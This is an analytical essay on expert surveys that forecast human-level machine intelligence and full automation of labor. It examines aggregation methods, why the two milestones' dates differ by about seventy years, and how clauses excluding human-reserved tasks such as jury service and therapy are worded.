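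Only 15 percent of those invited took part in 2023, so the results could be biased if the people who replied expected different dates from those who didn't. To reduce this bias, the team paid respondents and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were still only 84 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Equal participation would therefore have made the overall date slightly earlier. The regional gap was far larger in 2016, when the aggregate forecast was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 for those from North America.

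### From individual answers to one date

A respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to these points to show how the probability of HLMI rises over time. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has one adjustable number for shape and another for timescale. Two numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the researchers choose the curve with the smallest total squared error. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 percent, so the method can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

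The researchers then average the curves. If *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI within *t* years, the aggregate forecast from *n* respondents is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + … + *F<sub>n</sub>*(*t*)] / *n*.

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 percent. Suppose three people give even odds of HLMI within 10, 20 and 100 years, and each has the simplest kind of gamma curve, in which the chance that HLMI has not arrived halves every 10, 20 or 100 years respectively. The median of their answers is 20 years and the mean is 43, but the averaged curve reaches 50 percent after about 23 years. A very late answer therefore affects the published date, but much less than it affects a simple mean. Sarma and colleagues call the 2023 survey's date of 2047 a median estimate. It is the median of the averaged curve, which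 doesn't imply that half the respondents gave an earlier year. In the 2016 survey, the averaged curve reached 50 percent in 2061, four years later than the median respondent's date.

How the researchers asked for the three points mattered more. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability of HLMI by each. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, so a consistent forecaster should give matching answers to both forms. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave even odds of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, and the fixed-years group by 2057, 34 years away.

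Earlier surveys in the series showed the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate. They give the two equal weight, which produced the 2047 estimate. Because they have always combined them this way, the gap has little effect on comparisons between their surveys. It does make comparisons with other polls harder, since Müller and Bostrom, for example, used only fixed probabilities, which tend to give earlier dates. A gap of 17 years between equivalent questions also makes it doubtful that respondents would react precisely to a dated wage or a stated budget. Specifying these would mainly help people judge later whether the forecast had come true.

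### What the surveys found

All the HLMI dates are conditional on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who expected a world war in the 2030s was supposed to leave it out of the forecast. It is less clear whether a legal ban on advanced AI would count as such a disruption.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50 percent chance of HLMI |
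|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | not given here | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analyzed | 10% | 2042 |

Some accounts give the 2022 survey's original figure of 2059, which changed by a year after the researchers improved their code and data cleaning.

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues tested this shift among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents who were given fixed years tended to predict later dates, but even they expected HLMI in 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the combined sample in 2022.

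The 2023 respondents also estimated how much of the progress toward human-level performance in their own area of AI had happened while they worked in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question. The projection does not account for any acceleration, and reaching human level in one area is easier than beating workers at every task. Answers to the companion question on full automation of labor put the date many decades later.

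The results of the 2024 survey came out in September 2026, almost two years after the researchers collected the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the expected date for high-level machine intelligence had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The expected wait had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. The researchers think the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues it sampled from.

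All four dates are now best read as a record of what researchers believed at the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little progress. This is only indirect evidence about HLMI, since experts can underestimate the next 18 months and still be right about the 2040s. The surveys' near-term forecasts can be checked sooner. The 2016 respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2025, and that year passed without it, as they had thought most likely. The 2023 respondents gave the same chance by 2027.

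A newer poll used a much easier definition and got much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already existed and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. AI had advanced a great deal since December 2024, but this definition also had no cost condition, did not require every task and left out physical work. The poll can't show how much of the difference came from progress in AI and how much from the easier definition.

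## All tasks or all occupations: why the forecasts differ by seventy years

Some respondents to Grace's surveys gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. They were first told that an occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". As with HLMI, they were to ignore aspects of the work in which being human is an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". FAOL arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "machines could be built" to meet this standard in any occupation.

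That last phrase treats an occupation as a task. If it is one, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI can't arrive before FAOL. It might arrive later, because there may be tasks that nobody does for a living. A consistent forecaster should therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for any year *t*:

*P*(FAOL by *t*) ≥ *P*(HLMI by *t*).

The rule is slightly less strict if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer drafts contracts, advises clients and decides which problem to deal with first. Even if machines did each of these tasks better and more cheaply, coordinating the machines might cost something, so FAOL could come slightly after HLMI but is unlikely to come decades after.

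### The results of three surveys

Respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave the opposite order, and by a wide margin. Grace and colleagues list these aggregate dates in their 2024 preprint:

| Survey | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
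| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Sources give two dates for the 2016 survey's FAOL forecast, 2136 and 2138. Grace and colleagues' paper on that survey gives 120 years (2136) in the abstract and 122 years (2138) in the text. The 2024 preprint has 2138, and the 2025 journal version has 2136. The 120 looks rounded, so 2138 is probably closer to the original result, but two years hardly matter in a gap of more than seventy.

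The FAOL date is also much less stable than the HLMI date. It moved 26 years later between the first two surveys and then 48 years earlier in the fourteen months before the third, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13. The 48-year shift was probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.0052 among respondents given fixed probabilities).

The survey software randomly assigned each person to date either HLMI or FAOL, so the two groups should have been about equally optimistic. Something in the questions must have produced the gap. Nobody had to contradict themselves, because nobody dated both milestones.

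### The gap in the raw answers

The published dates come from curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers, and 2116 is far beyond any year they asked about in the fixed-years form, so the curve-fitting may have created the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024, gives the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting, which makes it possible to check this.

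| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

The gap is already there. People who chose their own years put even odds of FAOL 50 years later than even odds of HLMI. Those who were given fixed years thought HLMI fifteen times as likely as FAOL within two decades. They even gave FAOL a lower chance over 50 years than HLMI over 40. (The two questions had different final years because of an old mistake that the team kept so that surveys would stay comparable.)

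The curves do affect the exact date. A respondent who gave the three median answers for FAOL in the fixed-years form would have said 0 percent within 10 years, 2 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50. A gamma curve fitted to those points reaches 50 percent after roughly 150 years, three times the longest period in the question. The same answers would suit someone who expects a breakthrough in 80 years or someone who doubts that it will ever happen. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the aggregate hardly changed, so poor fits were not the problem. But the flexible curves also depend on assumptions about what respondents believed about later years.

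Adamczewski also found that the FAOL curves for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 percent. An average date such as 2116 falls between these groups and may match the expectations of few people in either. The HLMI curves also vary widely, but they are less strongly split.

### Disrupted science

Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Any FAOL respondents who expected a war or another catastrophe to halt research had a reason to give later dates.

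The raw answers show how pessimistic that group would have to be. Let *q* be the chance that science escapes major disruption for 20 years. FAOL should then be at least as likely as HLMI arriving in an undisrupted world:

*P*(FAOL within 20 years) ≥ *q* × *P*(HLMI within 20 years, given no disruption).

With the median answers, 0.02 ≥ *q* × 0.30, so *q* is at most about 7 percent, and the typical respondent would have to see at least a 93 percent chance of a major disruption to science by 2043. The mean answers, 12.3 percent for FAOL and 34.7 percent for HLMI, still require a chance of at least 65 percent. The calculation is rough because it combines answers from different people, but it seems unlikely that AI researchers held such views and that many of them also noticed the missing assumption. Disruption might account for a few years of the gap.

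### Why one occupation came later than every task

Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016 they expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, all before the HLMI date of 2061. Their forecasts for AI researchers were far later. The table shows the number of years until respondents expected a 50 percent chance of each milestone, grouped by where they were undergraduates.

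| Region | Every task (HLMI) | AI researcher | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 124 | 169 |

Machines that can do every task can presumably do AI research, yet the forecast for automating AI research was 50 to 79 years later than the forecast for all tasks. In the Asian group, it was also later than the forecast for all occupations, which include AI research. That result may be noise, because only 97 people in the whole survey answered the FAOL questions. The gap between AI research and all tasks is larger and harder to dismiss, and respondents gave their forecasts for AI research before they reached the question about all labor. An explanation of the seventy-year difference should therefore also explain why AI researchers thought their own job so hard to automate.

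Physical work does not explain the gap, although Grace and colleagues thought respondents might have pictured it only when asked about occupations. AI research involves little physical work, and surgery, which involves a great deal, was expected to be automated before HLMI. In 2023 the HLMI and FAOL groups came from a pool of respondents who expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, so they did not seem to expect robotics to remain unsolved until the next century. FAOL respondents also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The researchers sorted the answers with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The most common categories, which mostly involve mental work, were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design,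 entertainment, sports and media (39).

### What respondents may have meant by "task"

A narrower reading of "task" fits the AI researcher result better. Respondents may think of a task as something with clear instructions and a recognizable end, such as translating a page. An occupation also includes work that nobody has specified, such as noticing that a project is going wrong or deciding that the client needs something other than what they asked for. "Every task" literally includes this work too, but respondents may not have thought of it.

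The 2023 answers give some support to this. Respondents expected that within 19 years a machine could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Yet the occupations they most often named as the last to be automatable were in computing and mathematics. Someone can hold both views if they think writing papers is only part of a researcher's job, and that choosing questions and running a laboratory are much harder to automate.

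The 2016 gap is hard to explain by the survey's dozens of narrow example tasks, which might also have led respondents to think of tasks as small. In the 2016 questionnaire, the HLMI question came before the list of these tasks, so respondents had generally not yet seen them. If they had a narrow idea of a task, they probably had it before taking the survey.

### Thinking of the hardest occupation first

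Question order may have affected the FAOL group's forecasts. Its members considered four occupations, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. The HLMI group did not get these questions first. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job will probably be more cautious about "all" than someone who reads "every task" and imagines a typical one.

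This effect could be large. Suppose each of ten difficult occupations has a 90 percent chance of being automatable by 2060, and the chances are independent. The chance that all ten are automatable is then 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. A respondent who judges the whole list by a typical occupation will say 90 percent, while one who thinks about the occupation hardest to automate may say 35 percent or less. Progress in one occupation makes progress in others more likely, so the correct figure lies between 35 and 90 percent.

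If this is what happened, the FAOL group gave the more careful answers, because both definitions require machines to handle every case. That would be a reason to take the later dates more seriously as a record of researchers' beliefs, but not to trust 2116 itself, which depends heavily on extrapolation. This explanation only partly fits the AI researcher result. The survey asked about that occupation by name, so its late date cannot come from a search for the hardest case, although thinking about a familiar job in detail might have a similar effect.

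### Whether respondents forecast adoption

The FAOL group may have forecast when machines *would* take over all jobs instead of when they *could*, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise in the preprint based on their experience of testing the questions. The name "full automation of labor" encourages this reading because it seems to describe an economy, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" seems to describe a machine. The instruction about feasibility is also part of the definition of an automatable occupation. The definition of FAOL builds on that definition without repeating the instruction, so respondents may have forgotten it by the final question.

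A forecast of adoption could easily be seventy years later than a forecast of capability. If the law reserved even one occupation for people, or customers insisted that people do it, the adoption milestone would be delayed however good the machines were.

But the dates for single occupations don't look like forecasts of adoption. Regulators, unions and customers can all slow the replacement of truck drivers and shop assistants, yet the 2016 respondents gave those occupations 11 and 15 years. AI companies would presumably be among the first to use a machine that did AI research better and more cheaply, so slow adoption is a poor explanation for the very late date respondents gave AI researchers. We might also expect people who had adoption in mind to say that some jobs would always stay human, but fewer than 1 percent of those who chose their own years wrote "never" for a 50 percent chance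 of FAOL. This follows from the mean answer in Adamczewski's data, which is 784,000 years, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Some respondents may still have switched to forecasting adoption when they reached the final question. A mixture of readings would help to explain the two clusters that Adamczewski found, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues no longer mention adoption or physical work. They still list the missing assumption about science and the questions about specific occupations as possible causes, and add that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They still say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

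### Experiments that would decide

The existing answers can't distinguish between three explanations for the gap: a narrow reading of "task", attention to the hardest occupation, and a late switch to adoption. This is because everyone in the FAOL group answered the same questions in the same order. The anonymized data are public, so researchers could at least check whether people who named a physical job as the last to be automated gave later dates than people who named a mental one. To go further, they would have to vary the questions at random.

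| What to vary at random | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Tell some FAOL respondents to forecast adoption and others to forecast feasibility, immediately before the final question | If the adoption group gives much later dates, the others were not already forecasting adoption |
| Ask some HLMI respondents about the four occupations and the last occupation first | If their HLMI dates move toward the FAOL dates, the preparation causes much of the gap |
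| State in some HLMI questions that a whole occupation counts as a task | If the dates move later, people had been reading "task" too narrowly |
| Include the assumption about undisrupted science in some FAOL questions | If the dates move earlier, expected disruption matters |

If both groups in the adoption test give the same dates, they may all be forecasting adoption or all ignoring the instruction. A follow-up question would help: "In the year you gave, will people still be employed in occupations that machines could do better and more cheaply?" Anyone who had forecast the end of human employment would have to answer no.

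Researchers could also ask the same people for both dates, in random order. This would show whether individuals hold both views, and those who noticed a conflict could say which date they wanted to change. However, people who see two similar questions may assume that the researchers meant different things and invent a difference. Researchers should therefore analyze each person's first answer on its own.

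None of this requires an unusually large survey. Nearly 2,500 people answered one of the two questions in 2023, enough for six groups of about 400. The original gap was visible with only 97 people in the FAOL group.

### Combining the two questions into one date

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking about the same event and combines them. The reanalysis gives the two sets of answers equal weight by resampling the smaller FAOL group, then takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The result is a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

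Adamczewski argues for combining the two forecasts on practical grounds, because readers will remember only one number whatever the researchers publish, and if there are two, they can choose the one that suits them. Grace and colleagues also already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by 17 years for HLMI, so they do not object in principle to averaging answers to differently worded questions.

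The two cases are different, however. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms ask for points on the same curve, and nobody doubts that they concern the same event, but whether HLMI and FAOL do is disputed. Suppose half of a group takes a question to be about when a machine will be able to draft contracts more cheaply than a lawyer and answers 2029, while the other half takes it to be about when half of law firms will use such a machine and answers 2036. A combined date of about 2032 would describe neither event. The year 2073 has the same weakness if respondents understood the two questions differently. It also depends on weighting HLMI and FAOL equally, since counting each respondent once would have given HLMI more than two-thirds of the weight.

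Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median. The more secure recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree, which reports that give only a single year leave out. The middle half of respondents' estimates for the chance of automation ranged from 1 to 60 percent by 2048, and from 25 to 100 percent by 2103.

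### How the distinction gets lost

Most reports leave out FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A business-press article on the journal version, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, mentions full automation of labor in its opening, but its headline gives only the HLMI date. A forum post about the reanalysis, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, emphasized the later combined date instead. Its title is fair to readers who had heard only the HLMI date, but the combined date is later mainly because it includes the FAOL answers, and it does not show that researchers had changed their minds.

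RAND's 2026 report gives both dates but misdescribes the FAOL estimate. Sarma and colleagues write in the summary that it "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But the survey's definition includes an instruction to ignore adoption and requires only that machines "could be built". A later chapter explains the same 69-year difference as a framing effect, meaning that a change of wording altered the answers. That chapter also misquotes the HLMI definition, replacing the one that produced the 2047 date with Müller and Bostrom's easier one about "most human professions". Language models drafted most of the report's prose. The researchers who revised it say they had to correct drafts that confused distinct concepts, and they may have missed this case.

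RAND's summary presents deployment as a requirement of the estimate. RAND may have meant only to describe how respondents understood the question. Some of them may well have been thinking of deployment, and the preprint allows for that. But the summary cites the journal version, which no longer offers that explanation. An accurate summary would have said that some respondents may have taken FAOL to require deployment.

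RAND's own scheme separates the date when a capability exists from the date when people widely use it. A reader who applies that scheme to the summary will take 2047 as the date for capability and 2116 as the date for deployment. They will conclude that AI researchers expect almost seventy years between the two, although the survey included no question about how long deployment would take. A labor ministry that made this mistake might think it had two generations to prepare.

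## Jury service and other exclusions: how they are worded

Under the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, respondents ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. In the 2019 follow-up survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues told most of their respondents to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury". The newer wording excludes the whole task rather than only the aspects where being human is an advantage.

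A court has to accept jurors before they can listen to testimony, weigh the evidence, argue with each other and vote. The older clause excludes only the acceptance. A machine must still follow weeks of testimony, notice when a witness contradicts an earlier statement and judge whether the evidence proves guilt, all better than human jurors do. Researchers could test this without seating a machine on a jury by giving it recordings of old trials in which later evidence settled who was guilty. The newer clause makes this test unnecessary, because being unable to weigh evidence as a juror wouldn't keep a machine from meeting the milestone.

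Arguing with the other jurors is harder to classify under the older clause. If the jurors ignore a sound argument because it comes from a machine, being human is an advantage, and respondents should disregard the problem. But the machine has failed at part of the task if they ignore the argument because the machine explained it badly.

The clauses also differ in their grounds for exclusion. "Intrinsically" suggests an advantage that no change in the law could remove, yet a legislature could admit machines to juries. The jury example therefore stretches the older clause to cover advantages that come only from law or custom, and respondents have to guess how far it stretches. The newer clause explicitly covers law and custom. Legal restrictions are fairly easy to check, but the clause includes no test for cultural ones. For example, some diners prefer a human waiter, and it is unclear how many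 would have to insist on one for waiting tables to count as "culturally restricted".

The juror is also an odd example for the newer clause, because Zhang and colleagues count only tasks in the O\*NET database of occupations. Jury service is a civic duty rather than an occupation, so it was probably never in the database.

### A judge, a notary and a therapist

O\*NET lists about twenty tasks for *Judges, Magistrate Judges, and Magistrates*. The newer clause excludes most of the decisions, such as sentencing, ruling on evidence and granting divorces, because the law reserves them for human judges. It still includes preparatory work, such as reading pleadings and researching legal issues, because a clerk can do it. The older clause includes both, so a machine has to choose sentences better than judges do, although it needs no authority to impose them.

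Notaries examine documents, witness the signing and authenticate the result, according to the Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 2619.8 Notary*. Much of this is probably easier for a machine than sentencing, but a machine lacks legal standing, such as the commission a notary in Oregon holds. The older clause excludes the legal standing but still counts the checking. The newer clause excludes both, so it leaves out a task that machines might well be able to do.

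Whether the law bars AI from acting as a therapist depends on the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on August 1, 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). Under the Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and finding referrals, as long as they keep full responsibility for its use. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

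The table applies the Act to five tasks from O\*NET's *Mental Health Counselors*. Under the older clause, all five count in every state.

| Counselor's task | What AI may do in Illinois | Newer clause, if Illinois law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and maintain treatment records | The work, under a professional's responsibility | Counts |
| Refer clients to community resources | Find and organize the referrals | Counts |
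| Develop treatment plans | Draft a plan for a professional to review and approve | Unclear |
| Assess patients for risk of suicide | Probably nothing independent | Drops out |
| Encourage clients to express their feelings and develop insight | Nothing | Drops out |

Illinois lets a machine write a treatment plan but requires a human to approve it, so it is unclear whether the task is excluded. The older clause allows counting the writing and ignoring the approval, while the newer one requires keeping or dropping the whole task.

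The older clause is hard to apply to therapy for a different reason, which is that respondents must separate the counseling from the advantage of being human. Suppose clients improve by 10 points on a symptom scale with a human counselor and by 8 with a machine, but by 8 with either in text sessions where they don't know which they have. The human's other 2 points then come from the client's knowledge that a person is listening, and a respondent should ignore them. If clients still improved by 10 with the human in the blind sessions, the machine would be worse at the counseling itself. Running this trial in Illinois might be illegal, because the Act has no exception for research.

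The Act has an exception for peer support, which is a clearer example of an intrinsic advantage than jury service. Peer supporters are people "with lived experience" of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use. A machine can't have recovered from alcoholism, whatever legislators decide, though it might still give better advice than someone who has.

Licensing creates another ambiguity. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed individuals, which excludes unlicensed people as well as machines. If this makes therapy "restricted to humans", the same could apply to surgery, legal representation and any other work that requires a license only a person can hold. A respondent who reads the newer clause this way removes a large part of the economy from the forecast, while one who thinks only of laws that mention machines, or of offices such as judge and juror, removes very little.

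### What else changed in 2019

Zhang and colleagues rewrote most of the definition along with the exclusion clause. They called their version "human-level" machine intelligence and the older one "high-level", though both are abbreviated HLMI.

| Choice | Older wording | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Every task | More than 90 percent |
| List of tasks | None | All tasks in O\*NET |
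| Comparison worker | "Human workers" | The median human paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Machines | Unaided | Collectively |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | No condition |
| Feasibility | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | No instruction |
| Disruption to science | Assume none | No instruction |
| Exclusion | Aspects in which being human is an advantage | Tasks restricted to humans by law or culture |

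Several of these changes fill gaps in the older wording. The list makes clear that physical work counts, because O\*NET covers manual occupations. "Collectively" makes explicit that different machines may do different tasks. The machines are compared with a worker from a specified date who does the task for a living. Without a cost condition, the forecast no longer depends on future wages and chip prices.

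Dropping the instruction about feasibility was a loss, because respondents estimated when HLMI would "exist", and machines that could exist but that nobody has built would not obviously qualify. For single achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, Zhang and colleagues deliberately moved away from feasibility. They asked when somebody would have "achieved and made public" the result, instead of applying the one-year rule of 2016, because outsiders can check that more easily. Forecasters then also have to predict whether anyone will try. In 2022, machines had still not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the task was too hard or no large company had tried.

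### How a new law can move the milestone

The newer definition uses a worker in 2019 as the comparison but doesn't specify which year's legal restrictions apply. A respondent could apply those of 2019 or those in force when the forecast comes due. On the second reading, a legislature can bring about the milestone by changing the law, even if what machines can do stays the same.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks and the law reserves 60 for humans. Machines can do 840 of the other 940, or 89.4 percent, just short of the threshold. The legislature then reserves 20 more tasks, none of which machines can do. The machines' share rises to 840 of 920, or 91.3 percent, which meets the definition of human-level machine intelligence even though machines can do no more tasks than before.

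In general, if there are *N* tasks, the law reserves *r* of them, and machines can do *m* of the rest, the share is

*s* = *m* / (*N* − *r*).

The effect of a new law depends on which tasks it reserves:

| Change in the law | Tasks counted | Machines can do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 840 | 89.4% |
| Reserves 20 more that machines can't do | 920 | 840 | 91.3% |
| Reserves 20 more that machines can do | 920 | 820 | 89.1% |
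| Opens 20 reserved tasks that machines can't do | 960 | 840 | 87.5% |

Seven more reserved tasks of the right kind would have been enough to cross the threshold, because 840 is slightly more than 90 percent of 933. If the legislature reserved the 20 tasks one year and opened them again the next, the milestone would be met in the first year and unmet in the second.

The older exclusion clause avoids this if it is used with the same list and the same 90 percent threshold, because all 1,000 tasks then stay in the count. If machines could do the actual work in 45 of the 60 tasks that the law reserved at the start, their share is 885 of 1,000, or 88.5 percent, both before and after the new law.

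The direction of the error also depends on why legislators restrict the work. The Illinois Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Legislators with this aim will tend to reserve for humans the work that they think machines do badly. If they are right, each new restriction removes a failure from the count and raises the share of the remaining work that machines can do, so a law passed because AI is bad at therapy would bring the human-level AI milestone closer. Legislators who wanted to protect jobs would more likely reserve work that machines do well, which would push the milestone slightly further away.

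A single statute has little effect on a list as long as the real one. O\*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 entries in release 31.0, and 28 of them belong to mental health counselors. Removing all 28 would change the machines' share by less than 0.15 percentage points, and the Illinois statute applies in only one state. To match the jump in the invented example, legislatures would have to reserve nearly 400 tasks. Restrictions across medicine, law and education could plausibly reach that number.

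The newer clause would be more stable if it excluded only tasks that a named country's law reserved for humans on a stated date. It would also need to name a release of O\*NET, since the database is updated as occupations change. Cultural restrictions are harder to tie to a date because they are not written in statutes.

### Exclusions that no clause mentions

A threshold of 90 percent also excludes tasks, without specifying which ones, so the exclusions will be whichever tasks prove hardest to automate. Machines could fail at 1,883 of O\*NET's 18,838 tasks and still do more than 90 percent. Those 1,883 could include every task of 67 occupations with lists as long as the mental health counselor's. They could cover the work of judges, notaries and therapists, and also that of electricians and surgeons, which machines might fail at for reasons that have nothing to do with being human.

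Zhang and colleagues combine this allowance with the exclusion clause, which makes the definition more lenient than "more than 90 percent" suggests. In the invented economy, the clause excludes 60 of the 1,000 tasks, so machines must be able to do 847 of the remaining 940. They can reach the milestone even if 153 of the original tasks, or about 15 percent, are ones that they cannot do or that are reserved for people. Without the clause, if machines could do none of the reserved tasks, they would have to be able to do 901 of the other 940, or almost 96 percent.

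The allowance also gives every task equal weight. Sentencing defendants, part of a job that 25,900 Americans held in 2023, counts as much as a task that millions of shop workers do every day. Tasks that O\*NET classes as "supplemental" because they are less relevant or less important to the occupation count as much as the core ones.

Limiting a question to non-physical work, as an expert panel did in 2026, has a similar effect. Suppose 580 of the 940 unreserved tasks are non-physical, and machines can do 550 of those and 290 of the 360 physical ones. Machines can then do 89.4 percent of all 940 tasks but 94.8 percent of the non-physical ones. The limit is meant to set robotics aside, but it also removes a good deal of work in which people may want a human, such as bathing a patient or looking after a toddler. It leaves in the judge's rulings and most of the therapist's conversations, so it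 can't replace a clause about being human, although it excludes some of the same work.

### Whether the new wording changed the forecasts

Most of the changes made the milestone easier to reach, so one would expect earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, and 289 gave forecasts under the newer definition. They also recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They could match answers from both years for 49 of these people, who saw the older wording both times.

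| Group | Wording | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Older | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| 2019 survey, new respondents | Newer | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| Panel, answers from 2016 | Older | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| Panel, answers from 2019 | Older | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

The 2016 survey's date here is 2058, rather than the 2061 Grace's team published, because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual curves differently. They used the curves' median shape and median timescale, whereas Grace's team averaged the probabilities.

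In 2019, people who saw the newer wording gave a date 16 years earlier than people who saw the older one, but the groups were different. In 2016, the panel's date was already four years later than the full sample's. People who had been undergraduates in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were also less likely to answer a second time.

Comparing changes over time removes some of this difference. The panel's date moved 14 years later with the wording unchanged, while the date from the main samples moved only 2 years later with the easier wording. If everyone's views had shifted as the panel's did, the new definition would have made the forecast about 12 years earlier:

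(2060 − 2058) − (2076 − 2062) = −12.

This estimate is uncertain because the panel's shift may be noise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a shift that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. It also came mainly from the 22 people who received fixed years (*p* = 0.03), while the 27 who received fixed probabilities showed no clear change (*p* = 0.86). If the panel's real shift was zero, the new wording had almost no effect.

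The answers about single achievements make a small effect more likely. Of the 18 achievements in both surveys, the 2019 respondents put 13 earlier than the 2016 respondents had, even though "achieved and made public" is a harder standard than "feasible". The date for a *New York Times* bestseller moved almost 25 years earlier. Respondents had apparently become more optimistic about specific abilities and had an easier definition of HLMI, yet their date for HLMI did not change. People who expected the single achievements early also did not tend to expect HLMI early. Many respondents probably answered from a general sense of when machines would rival people, as the similar dates in Walsh's survey also suggested.

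None of these results isolates the effect of the exclusion clause, because Zhang and colleagues changed it together with the threshold, the cost condition and everything else. Measuring its effect would require a survey that randomly varied only that sentence. The effect on forecasts may well be small, since respondents who barely react when "every task" becomes "more than 90 percent" are unlikely to notice the difference between a task and an aspect of one. The wording would still matter to anyone who later had to decide whether the forecast had come true.

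### The same clause in a survey of the American public

The newer clause first appeared in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, also led by Baobao Zhang and reported by GovAI, a research center on AI governance. The report's chapter *High-level machine intelligence* sets the milestone at the point when machines outperform the median person of 2018 at "almost all tasks" that mattered to the economy then. It excludes tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury", the same wording as in 2019. The definition does not quantify "almost all". The median person also may not do the task for a living, which is the same weakness as in Müller and Bostrom's "typical human".

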